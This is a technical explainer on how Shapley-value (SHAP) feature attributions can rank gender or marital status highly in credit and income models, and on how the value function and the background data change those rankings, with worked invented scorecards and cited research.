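# Why Shapley values can rate gender or marital status as highly important, and how to interpret the result

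## What a Shapley value says about gender or marital status

Shapley values divide a joint result among the parties that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players form groups and earn a payoff together. Machine-learning analysts now use the same calculation to divide a model's prediction among the columns of data that went into it, giving each column a signed share. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known methods for doing this, called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is also the name of a software library.

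A tabular model takes one row of a table, often the record of one person, and returns a number such as a credit score or a probability of default. Each column is a feature. Some features are protected attributes, meaning personal characteristics that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (central provision: U.S. Code, *Scope of prohibition*) bars US creditors from discriminating against an applicant on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The original 1974 act covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added the rest two years later.

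When an analyst trains an income or credit model on such a table and ranks the features by their SHAP values, marital status or gender is sometimes near the top. In *Census income classification with scikit-learn*, a tutorial in the SHAP library's documentation that predicts whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, marital status is the most important feature on average. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained credit-default models on 30,000 records from Taiwan and found that marital status outranked every financial variable whenever they included it. In *Explainable Federated Learning for U.S. State-Level Financial Distress Modeling* (2025), a combined gender and age feature ranks above annual income.

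A plot that ranks gender or marital status highly does not alone establish that the model discriminates, though it may well do so. The models that Navya and colleagues trained showed almost no difference between men and women on three standard measures of group fairness, even though marital status ranked highest. Misreadings are common. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

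### The formula and a two-feature example

An attribution is the part of one prediction, positive or negative, that the method assigns to one feature. The method computes it from what the model would output, on average, if the analyst knew only some of the person's features. A set of known features is a coalition, and the value function, *v*, gives the expected output for each coalition. To do this, it has to fill in the unknown features, usually with values from background data, a set of rows representing the people with whom the analyst is comparing this person.

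The Shapley value of feature *i* is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the full set of features, *d* is how many there are, and *S* runs over every coalition that leaves out feature *i*. The bracket holds the change in expected output when feature *i* joins the coalition. The fraction is a weight. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, it equals the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before feature *i* when the features arrive in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can arrive.

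In an invented scorecard, every applicant starts with 40 points. A high income adds 12, and a man with a high income gets another 16. The four combinations of gender and income are equally common, so the average score is 50. The applicant in this example is a woman with a high income, so she scores 52.

If the analyst knows only that she is a woman, the expected score is 46, the average for women. If the analyst knows only that her income is high, it is 60, the average for people with high incomes. With two features there are just two orders to consider:

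| Order of arrival | Gender's contribution | Income's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, then income | 46 − 50 = −4 | 52 − 46 = +6 |
| Income, then gender | 52 − 60 = −8 | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| Average | −6 | +8 |

Gender gets −6 and income gets +8. Together they make +2, which is the distance between her score and the average.

A man with the same income scores 68, so changing her gender would raise her score by 16 points. Her gender's attribution is only −6 because half of it comes from a step in which her income is still unknown, and because the comparison group in both steps includes women as well as men. As Kumar and colleagues put it, the attributions explain why the model returned this output rather than the average one. They add that the average may not be an outcome anyone would expect. In the invented scorecard, nobody scores the average of 50.

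### The axioms, and the game they apply to

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a proof. Shapley showed in 1953 that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same attribution.
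- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two payoffs, a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in each. For a model that adds up many decision trees, this means that an analyst can explain each tree separately and add the results.

Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom are hard to object to. Additivity is more contentious, and Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient". They also show that, without it, a rule could give zero to features that make no difference and split the payoff equally among the others. That rule would give gender and income the same credit in any scorecard that used both, however many points each was worth. So additivity is useful in simple models, though it is less obvious that anyone should want it in complicated ones.

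The axioms determine how to divide a payoff once somebody has defined the value function, but they don't determine which value function to use, and different choices can lead to different answers. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, illustrate this with a toy model for a moving company that recommends only men who are good lifters. They calculated exact attributions for one applicant, a man who lifts well, under the games that four existing methods define. Being male received 0.028, 0.050, 0.075 or 0.375 of a recommendation score of 1. All four figures are correct Shapley values. The methods differ in how they fill in an unknown feature, for instance whether they ignore the known features (a marginal value function) or pick values that are likely given them (a conditional value function).

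The analyst also chooses the payoff, which can be something other than one person's score. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) divide the gap between men's and women's outcomes in a census income classifier. Age, weekly working hours and marital status all contribute to that gap. Under most of the five related division rules they tried, age and hours counted against women, while marital status counted against men. These results describe a difference between groups, and the attributions for a particular man or woman can be quite different. A claim that marital status has a high Shapley value is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the payoff.

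### How the method divides an interaction

Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. Suppose the invented scorecard were purely additive and gave men 10 points, whatever their income, and that half of the applicants were men. Every man would get +5 for gender and every woman −5, regardless of the order in which features are added.

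Interactions are harder because the effect of one feature depends on another, so there is no natural way to divide the credit. Another invented scorecard gives 100 points to married men and 0 to everyone else, and an analyst explains a married man's score by comparing him with an unmarried woman. Changing only her gender or only her marital status to match his leaves the score at 0, while changing both raises it to 100. The second change therefore adds all 100 points, whichever feature it is. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so gender and marital status each get 50 points.

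Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explainable AI for Trees* that all features in an AND condition deserve equal credit. They criticize an older shortcut for explaining trees because it gives much less credit to splits near the top of a tree than to those near the bottom. Equal splitting is a reasonable convention, but Kumar and colleagues are less convinced by it. They show that in a model that multiplies independent features centered on zero, every feature receives an equal share of the prediction, even if one value is far larger than the others.

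In the second scorecard, marriage alone adds nothing to the score, since a married woman scores 0, yet marital status receives an attribution of 50. A tall bar for marital status can thus contain half of an effect that exists only for men. Lundberg and colleagues also developed SHAP interaction values, which assign amounts to pairs of features as well as to single ones. Here they would assign the full 100 points to the pair of gender and marital status.

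### One person's attribution and the ranking over many people

Everything so far concerns a single prediction, which researchers call a local explanation. Merrick and Taly give an example from the census income data, using a model with five features and a well-educated person whose predicted chance of a high income was surprisingly low. The average prediction across the dataset was 0.24. Relative to that average, marital status contributed −0.10, the person's family relationship −0.04, capital gains −0.03 and education −0.01, while age contributed almost nothing. Together these bring the prediction down to about 0.06, and marital status accounts for more than half of the drop.

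Another person in the same data can have a very different explanation. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, plot the attributions for an individual whose low prediction comes mostly from the absence of capital gains. (Their model is a different one, and its output is in log-odds, a rescaled probability.)

A ranked plot is a global explanation, which combines many local ones. Typically it averages the absolute values of each feature's attributions over people. In the first invented scorecard, gender's attribution is −6 for women and +6 for men among applicants with high incomes, and −2 and +2 among those with low incomes. The plot would show 4 for gender and 10 for income. Nobody in the data has a gender attribution of 4, and the plot does not show who gains and who loses.

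Averaging also hides the difference between a feature that matters a little for everyone and one that matters a lot for a few people. In SHAP's *Census income classification with XGBoost*, a second tutorial on the same data, the relationship feature has more total impact than capital gains, although capital gains shift a small number of predictions by a large amount. With protected attributes, this can hide a serious problem. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes an analysis of US mortgage applications by Babaei and colleagues, in which race appeared to have limited influence across the full sample but was highly influential for large loans. A low position in the overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model treats everyone alike.

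### How software estimates Shapley values

The formula uses the value of every possible coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Two features make 4 coalitions, 14 make 16,384 and 20 make more than a million. Each value is an average over background rows, and the analyst must compute them all again for each person. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, unless the model has structure that the software can exploit.

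KernelSHAP avoids this by computing the value of only a sample of the coalitions. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts a coalition's value from which features are present, and the regression coefficients are the attributions. The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, a regression over all the coalitions would return the exact Shapley values. A regression over a sample returns an approximation. KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any type of model.

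TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and models that combine them, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. It tracks how all the coalitions would flow down each tree's branches, so it doesn't have to evaluate them one at a time. Computing time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. In the SHAP tutorial with XGBoost, explaining more than 30,000 people under a model of over a thousand trees takes a minute or two. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that for one of their medical datasets, sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to reach low-variance results.

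TreeSHAP computes Shapley values without sampling error, but the results are exact only for the value function used. The software offers more than one, and Sarpong and Commey note that these give different attributions when features are correlated.

### Possible reasons for a large value

A high rank for gender or marital status can have several causes, and more than one may apply. It makes sense to check them in roughly this order, starting with the choices that define the game.

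1. The value function. Under a conditional value function, a feature can earn credit for helping to predict some other feature that the model uses, even if the model never uses the feature itself.
2. The background data. An attribution describes the distance from a comparison group, so a different group can produce a different number. The SHAP tutorial that ranks marital status first compares everybody with one row made up of median values.
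3. Correlated columns. Census tables often record sex, marital status and family relationship separately, though the three overlap heavily, and credit can move between them. Overlap with other columns can also make a feature a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected attribute. Navya and colleagues interpret marital status in the Taiwanese data this way.
4. The encoding, the output scale and the ranking. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), the measured importance of age in an income model rises as the number of age brackets increases. The first SHAP tutorial has a starker case. Its developers multiplied the occupation codes by 1,000, and occupation dominated the explanations until they standardized the columns and retrained the model.
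5. Variation between runs. Sampling error can shift an attribution, and so can training the model again with another random seed.
6. The model really does rely on the attribute. Nobody should treat this as the unlikely option. In the version of the census data that *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) uses for a loan scenario, 31 percent of men have the favorable outcome and only 11 percent of women do, so a model has something to gain from using sex. The researchers trained one without fairness constraints and then searched the data for people who were identical in every feature except sex. They found a man and a woman for whom the model made different loan recommendations.

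## Deciding how a feature is treated as absent

A trained model needs a value in every column, so an analyst cannot find out what it would predict without knowing an applicant's gender by leaving the gender cell empty. The value function is the rule for choosing what to put there. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential modeling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Analysts can easily make this choice by accident because the software has a default.

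### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

Let *f* be the model, *x* the row of the person whose prediction needs explaining, and *X* a row drawn at random from the data. *S* is the set of known features and *S̄* is the set of all the others. The marginal value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The analyst keeps the person's known values and copies the unknown ones from randomly drawn rows, whoever those rows belong to. The conditional value function is

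$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here the analyst averages only over people who share the known values. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, illustrates the difference with a small table of data. The marginal method uses every row and overwrites the known column with the person's value, while the conditional method throws away the rows in which that column doesn't already match. The causal value function is

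$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that somebody sets the features to these values rather than observing them, and that any effects on the other features follow.

Each formula suits a different question. An analyst needs the marginal version to find out whether the model uses the gender column. The conditional version measures how much learning a person's gender tells us about the prediction, whether the model uses gender directly or through features correlated with it. The causal version estimates how the prediction would change if gender were different and everything that depends on it changed too.

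When the features are unrelated, as they were in the first invented scorecard, the choice makes no difference. That scorecard gives everyone 40 points, adds 12 for a high income, and adds another 16 for a man with a high income. Suppose now that half of the applicants are men, and that 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women have high incomes. The average score is then 52.4. The applicant is again the woman with a high income, who scores 52.

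If the analyst knows only that the applicant is a woman, the marginal version draws her income from the whole population, half of whom have high incomes, and the expected score is 46. The conditional version draws it from other women, which gives 42.4. The causal version requires the analyst to specify which feature influences the other. If gender influences income but income does not influence gender, making the applicant a woman lowers her chance of a high income, and the expected score is again 42.4. Giving an applicant a high income, however, does not change the applicant's gender.

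| Value function | Expected score if only "woman" is known | Expected score if only "high income" is known | Gender's attribution | Income's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 46 | 60 | −7.2 | +6.8 |
| Conditional | 42.4 | 64.8 | −11.4 | +11.0 |
| Causal | 42.4 | 60 | −9.0 | +8.6 |

In every row, the two attributions add up to −0.4, which is her score minus the average. Gender's attribution ranges from −7.2 to −11.4, even though the scorecard, the applicant and the population stay the same.

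### A model that hires only men

Merrick and Taly show how much the versions can differ when the question is discrimination. The table below gives the mix of applicants to the moving company in their example and the recommendations of three models. The first two models are theirs, and the third was made up for this report.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Hires only men | Hires only men who lift well | Hires anyone who lifts well (invented) |
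|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, weak lifter | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, weak lifter | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, good lifter | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model that hires only men gives a recommendation of 1 to a male applicant who is a good lifter. The average recommendation is 0.9, because 90 percent of applicants are men, so the Shapley values of his features add up to the difference, 0.1.

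Under the conditional version, learning that he is male raises the expected recommendation from 0.9 to 1. Learning that he lifts well also raises it to 1, since every good lifter in the data is a man. The fact learned first adds the whole 0.1 and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.05. Under the marginal version, knowing that he lifts well leaves the expected recommendation at 0.9, because the analyst draws a gender for him from all applicants. "Male" gets 0.1 and "good lifter" gets 0.

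Merrick and Taly point out that the conditional result is misleading about fairness, because it divides the credit equally between gender and a legitimate qualification when the model depends only on gender. The marginal figure of 0.10 is also small for a model that uses only gender, but that is because the comparison group is already 90 percent male.

The invented third model, which never uses gender, shows the opposite problem. For the same applicant, the conditional version gives "male" 0.028 and "good lifter" 0.472, the same figures that Merrick and Taly report for the model that hires only men who lift well. The two models agree on every applicant in the data because no woman in the data lifts well, but only the third model would hire a woman who did. The conditional version considers only realistic applicants, so it gives both models the same values. The marginal version gives "male"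 0.05 in the model that requires it and 0 in the model that doesn't.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, turn this into a short proof. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always identical. The model returns the first and ignores the second. For the conditional version, the four expected outputs are:

- with nothing known, 1/2
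- with only the first feature known, its value, *x*
- with only the second known, also *x*, because the second reveals the first
- with both known, *x*

The second feature therefore contributes *x* − 1/2 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, *x*/2 − 1/4, or 1/4 when *x* is 1. The feature the model uses also gets 1/4. Under the marginal version, knowing the second feature leaves the expected output at 1/2, and that feature gets 0.

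This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never changes the value function. The model ignores the feature, but the feature does change the conditional expectation, which is the value function here.

Nor does the effect require perfect duplicates. Rozenfeld works through a linear model with two standardized features whose correlation is ρ. If the model ignores the first feature and multiplies the second by β, the first still receives

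$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\beta\,x_1$$

So the credit that an unused gender column receives grows in proportion to its correlation with a column that the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, the conditional version rated it as important and reduced the relative importance of the other four. The marginal version gave it no credit.

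Under the conditional version, gender can score high even if the model doesn't use it. A high conditional ranking therefore means that gender and the predictions are related in the data, but not necessarily that the model uses gender.

### The argument for the marginal version

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they replaced them with marginal ones, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations in the first place, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" it with better estimates of the conditional version.

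Their argument distinguishes a person's actual characteristics from the values entered into the model. An applicant's gender may affect her income in the real world, but changing the gender field from "female" to "male" on the application does not change the income field. If the aim is to explain what the algorithm does, the relevant intervention is on the fields, and it leaves the other fields with their usual joint distribution. Averaging over that distribution gives the marginal formula, so an analyst can use the formula without any theory of how gender, income and marriage affect each other in society.

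This is why many papers and the SHAP software call the marginal version "interventional". The name is unfortunate because the causal version also involves an intervention, but on the person rather than on the model's inputs.

Rozenfeld also argues against the conditional version. For two correlated features, one can assume that the first influences the second, or the reverse, and compute attributions under each assumption. The average of the two sets equals the conditional attributions. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and calls it fundamentally flawed. The algebra is right, but the conclusion only undermines the conditional version if someone reads the attributions causally. An auditor who only wants to know how much information a column carries is not claiming that it causes anything.

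Rozenfeld accepts that the marginal version can evaluate the model on unrealistic rows, but regards this as a practical problem that analysts can often reduce.

### The argument for the conditional version

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) observe in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that features in real data are very rarely independent. If the goal is to estimate the conditional expectation, software that assumes independence may be very inaccurate, even for a simple linear model.

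They tested this on simulated data, for which they could calculate the correct answer. In one experiment with three features and a linear model, standard KernelSHAP worked well when the features were independent. Once the correlation exceeded 0.05, all their alternatives were more accurate than KernelSHAP. These alternatives estimate the missing values from the known ones, for example by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution or giving more weight to training rows that resemble the person.

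The experiment treats conditional Shapley values as the true ones. Its result is convincing evidence that KernelSHAP estimates conditional attributions poorly when features are correlated, but it doesn't show that analysts should want conditional attributions, and Janzing and colleagues would say that they shouldn't.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger argument for anyone worried about discrimination. Suppose that the other columns together determine a person's gender. A developer could then rewrite the model to infer gender from those columns instead of reading it directly. The new model would make the same predictions as the old one for everybody in the data. Gender's marginal attribution would fall to zero, even though the people whom the old model disadvantaged would be no better off.

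Frye and colleagues did a version of this with census income data. They trained a neural network to predict income, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the data. The overall attribution for sex dropped to zero under the marginal version, but the explanations of the two models were similar under the conditional version.

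I find it hard to imagine a better demonstration that a marginal value of zero is not a clean bill of health.

 The zero is accurate as a statement about the sex column, and it says very little about how the model treats men and women.

Frye and colleagues' second argument is that if a model predicts as well as the data allow, the conditional value of a set of features becomes the probability of the outcome given those features alone. The attributions then describe how informative each feature is about the real outcome. They checked this with a random forest that predicts whether people have used LSD from ten yes-or-no facts, mostly about other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. These figures agreed with the conditional attributions of the original forest.

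That property is useful for studying drug use, but only partly helpful to an auditor, because an attribution that mostly describes the data is not specific to the model being audited.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg, argue that neither version is right in general. They call the marginal version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data".

For a linear model, the marginal version gives each feature β(*x* − μ), whether or not the features are correlated. The conditional version has no such simple form when they are correlated. In a simulation with three features, coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, and a person whose value is 1 on each, both versions give 1, 2 and 3 when the features are independent. When the features are correlated, the conditional version shares the credit between them.

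Chen and colleagues use a loan experiment to argue for the marginal version. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten values with the average, one at a time in that order. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional ranking, so the marginal ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. But the test favors the marginal version by design, because replacing a value with the mean in a linear model changes the output by exactly β(*x* − μ), which is the marginal attribution. They acknowledge this connection.

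Their second experiment instead favors conditional attribution. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They predicted the response with a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution. A biologist looking for candidate genes would therefore prefer conditional attribution, since it gives credit to genes the model skipped.

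However, Chen and colleagues got similar results by applying the marginal version to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional version took six hours. So even when the question is about the data, changing the model may answer it in less computing time than changing the value function.

Kumar and colleagues are less optimistic and call the choice a "catch-22". The conditional version requires the analyst to model how all the features relate to one another, which for *d* features means up to 2^*d* distributions. Its results also depend on which columns the analyst includes. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the feature that the model uses gets 1/4 when its unused copy is included and 1/2 when it isn't. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version, with a third feature in the model, and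 show that two fairness audits of the same function can produce different numbers because only one includes a perfect copy of a sensitive column.

One objection to the marginal version is that it relies on the model's behavior on rows unlike any it was trained on. For example, if one column is the product of two others, filling it in at random will almost always give a value that doesn't equal that product. The model's outputs on these rows affect the explanation, although they may have nothing to do with what the model learned.

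For protected attributes, Chen and colleagues' position is the most practical, but Kumar and colleagues' objections limit how much we can rely on any single Shapley value.

### Following consequences through a causal graph

Both versions leave out something people often mean when they say gender affected a decision. A woman may have a lower score because the model penalizes women, or because being a woman affected her career and the model penalizes her career. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) proposes the causal version to count both effects and report them separately.

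Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into a direct effect and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output when the feature's own value changes and the other features keep their distribution. The indirect effect comes from the shift that this change causes in the other features. In the correlated scorecard above, gender's causal attribution of −9.0 consists of a direct effect of −7.2, which equals the marginal attribution, and an indirect effect of −1.8 through income. They point out that marginal attributions can represent only direct effects, and so ignore root causes that work through other features.

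Their main example is bike rental in Washington, D.C. They compared October 10 and December 3, 2012, which had similar predicted rentals and temperatures of about 13 degrees Celsius, cool for October and warm for December. The marginal version attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal version, which treated season as a cause of weather, gave credit to both season and temperature, so its explanations for the two days differed.

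The analyst has to supply causal knowledge for this approach, though not a complete causal graph. Heskes and colleagues require a partial ordering of the features, plus a judgment about whether features on the same level are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. These assumptions can change the result even when the data and the model stay the same. In one of their examples, the model ignores the first feature and uses the second. The first feature gets half of the credit for the indirect effect if it influences the second, but none if the second influences it.

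Sex is relatively easy to place in such an ordering, since income and occupation do not cause it. Marital status is much harder, because income may affect whether people marry, marriage may affect what they earn, and age affects both. Two reasonable analysts could draw different graphs and report different attributions for the same model.

Another option is to keep the causal ordering but change the Shapley formula so that causes always enter before their effects. The results are called asymmetric Shapley values. In the correlated scorecard, gender would always come first and receive −10, and income would receive +9.6. Heskes and colleagues warn that this method is fragile. For a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, both features receive 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first precedes the second, even though neither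 influences the other, the first receives 0 and the second 1/2.

Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. Rozenfeld instead welcomes causal information, arguing that an analyst who states no causal assumptions still makes them implicitly. Rozenfeld is right about this, but the causal information helps readers only if the analyst publishes the causal graph alongside the attributions.

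### What the software computes

Most practitioners never write down a value function. They call a library, and what they get depends on the algorithm and its settings.

KernelSHAP computes the marginal version, despite the conditional definition in the original paper. For each coalition it keeps the person's known values, takes the unknown ones from *K* background rows, and averages the outputs:

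$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

It draws the background values without regard to the known ones, which is where the independence assumption enters.

TreeSHAP has two modes. The older, path-dependent mode needs no background data because it uses the training-row counts stored in the trees. At each split, if the feature is treated as present, the algorithm follows the person's branch. If the feature is treated as absent, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. The newer, interventional mode uses a set of background rows to estimate the marginal version.

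The path-dependent mode was meant to approximate the conditional version, but in general it estimates neither that nor the marginal version, even with very large datasets, although it matches the marginal version when the features are independent (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*). Kumar and colleagues classify it as conditional, but note that it gives no credit to a feature that appears in none of the trees, because the trees contain no information about it. Frye and colleagues found that in their drug-use example it roughly tracked the marginal attributions, with extra credit for the most predictive feature, since trees tend to split on that feature first.

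| Method | How it fills in an unknown feature | Can a column that the model never reads get credit? |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Values from background rows | No, apart from sampling error |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Values from background rows | No |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Both branches, weighted by training rows | No, but credit depends on the layout of the trees |
| Conditional estimators, such as those of Aas and colleagues | Values that are likely given the known ones | Yes |

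The dependence on layout is a serious defect. Filom and colleagues built two decision trees on features A and B that return the same output for every input. The output is 2.03 when B is low. When B is high, it is 1 if A is low and 2 if A is high. One tree splits on B first and the other on A first. Filom and colleagues chose the mix of data so that the two first splits score almost equally well in training, so either tree could easily result.

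Now take the people with a low A and a high B, who make up 27 percent of the data. Their output is 1 and the average is about 1.74. The parameters that Filom and colleagues chose give these attributions:

| | A's attribution | B's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on B first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on A first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

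If A were gender, it would be the more important feature in one tree and the less important in the other, even though both trees give every applicant the same score. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) contains a similar pair of trees, where the path-dependent mode gives one feature a positive attribution in the first tree and a negative one in the second.

The SHAP library selects the mode through the `feature_perturbation` setting, which takes the values `interventional` and `tree_path_dependent`. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the developers had changed the tree explainer to fit the marginal view, and Filom and colleagues reported in 2023 that `interventional` was the default. Since the behavior has changed before, it is safer to set the mode explicitly and record it with the library version. The interventional mode needs background rows, so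 an analyst who supplied none should check which mode ran.

Filom and colleagues cite documentation that recommends using between 100 and 1,000 background rows. More rows give a more accurate estimate, but computing time grows in proportion.

### Which version to use for a protected attribute

An analyst checking whether a model uses gender or marital status should start with the marginal version, computed with KernelSHAP or with TreeSHAP in interventional mode. It is the only one of the three value functions for which a nonzero attribution, apart from sampling error, implies that the output depends on that column. A high marginal rank for gender is therefore evidence that the model uses gender directly, and the analyst should investigate it as such.

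A marginal value near zero rules out much less, because the model may be reconstructing gender from other columns, as the altered census model of Frye and colleagues could. The analyst can check for this by computing the conditional version for the same people, with the protected attribute on the list of features even if the model doesn't take it as an input. A large conditional value alongside a marginal value near zero suggests that other columns are acting as proxies. The analyst should also say which columns were on the list, since adding or removing one changes the numbers.

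Comparing average predictions for women and men is often a simpler check. The first step of the conditional calculation, in which gender is the only known feature, is the average prediction for women minus the average for everyone. In the correlated scorecard, women average 42.4 points and men 62.4. This gap is easier to explain to a regulator than a Shapley value, and it doesn't require a model of how all the features are related.

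The causal version suits questions about the total effect of gender, including its effect on things like income, when the analyst can defend a causal ordering. For marital status, it would be wise to compute the causal values under at least two plausible orderings. If the conclusion depends on the ordering, the attribution can't settle the question.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a poor choice for any of these purposes. An analyst who has inherited a path-dependent ranking should recompute it in interventional mode before drawing conclusions about gender, because the path-dependent method could rank gender differently for another tree with identical predictions.

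## Choosing the background data

The analyst supplies the background rows for KernelSHAP and the interventional mode of TreeSHAP, often using a sample of the training data without much thought. Yet the same woman, with the same score from the same model, can receive a large negative attribution for gender, a small one or none, depending on which people are in the background data.

### An average of one-to-one comparisons

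The simplest background is one other applicant's row, *r*. For each coalition, the model scores a hybrid row with the person's values for the known features and *r*'s values for the rest. The hybrid is *r* when no features are known and the person's row when all are known, so the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and *r*'s.

Merrick and Taly call this a single-reference game. They prove that a marginal attribution against a background of *K* rows is the average of the attributions against each row separately:

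$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i\bigl(x,\, x^{(k)}\bigr)$$

The marginal value function averages the model's output over the *K* background rows, so it is the average of *K* single-row value functions. Shapley values are linear in the payoff because they satisfy the additivity axiom and multiplying a payoff by a constant multiplies every share by the same constant. The attributions are therefore the average of the *K* single-row attributions. The conditional value function doesn't split up this way because the rows it averages over change with the set of known features.

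The first invented scorecard, which gives 16 extra points only to men with high incomes, shows the result at work. There are only four kinds of people with whom to compare the woman with a high income, who scores 52:

| Reference applicant | Reference's score | Her gender's attribution | Her income's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, high income | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, low income | 40 | 0 | +12 |
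| Man, high income | 68 | −16 | 0 |
| Man, low income | 40 | −8 | +20 |

In the last row, changing his gender to hers before changing his income makes no difference, because gender doesn't affect the score at low incomes. Changing it after his income has gone up lowers the score by 16 points. Gender's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −8, even though she outscores him.

If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the averages are −6 for gender and +8 for income, the same values that the formula gave at the start. In the correlated population, where 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women have high incomes, the shares from top to bottom are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Weighting the same four comparisons by these shares gives marginal attributions of −7.2 for gender and +6.8 for income. The model is the same in both cases, so the attributions differ only because of the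 weights.

The table also shows that her gender gets 0 whenever the reference is another woman, because replacing "female" with "female" doesn't change the model's input. This holds for any model. A person's attribution for gender is therefore the share of the background with a different gender, multiplied by the average attribution against those people. In the even population that is one half times −12, or −6.

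A badly chosen background can hide a model's use of gender, but it can't make a model that ignores the gender column appear to use it. Merrick and Taly prove that an unused column gets a Shapley value of 0 whatever the background is.

### Why members of a smaller group get larger values

In an additive model, the output is a constant plus a separate term for each feature, β times the feature's value. Replacing a reference's value with the person's own changes the output by β(*x* − *r*), no matter which other features have already changed. Averaging over the background rows gives

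$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{r}_i)$$

where *r̄* is the feature's average in the background. This is the same as the linear formula that Lundberg and Lee gave, except that it makes plain whose average it is. An analyst who changes the background changes the average and, with it, the attribution.

The invented scorecard adds 10 points for men and otherwise treats everyone alike. Its coefficient on being male is 10, and the background average of that variable is the share of men in the background data.

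| Background | A woman's attribution for gender | A man's attribution for gender |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent men | −9 | +1 |
| Half men, half women | −5 | +5 |
| Men only | −10 | 0 |
| Women only | 0 | +10 |

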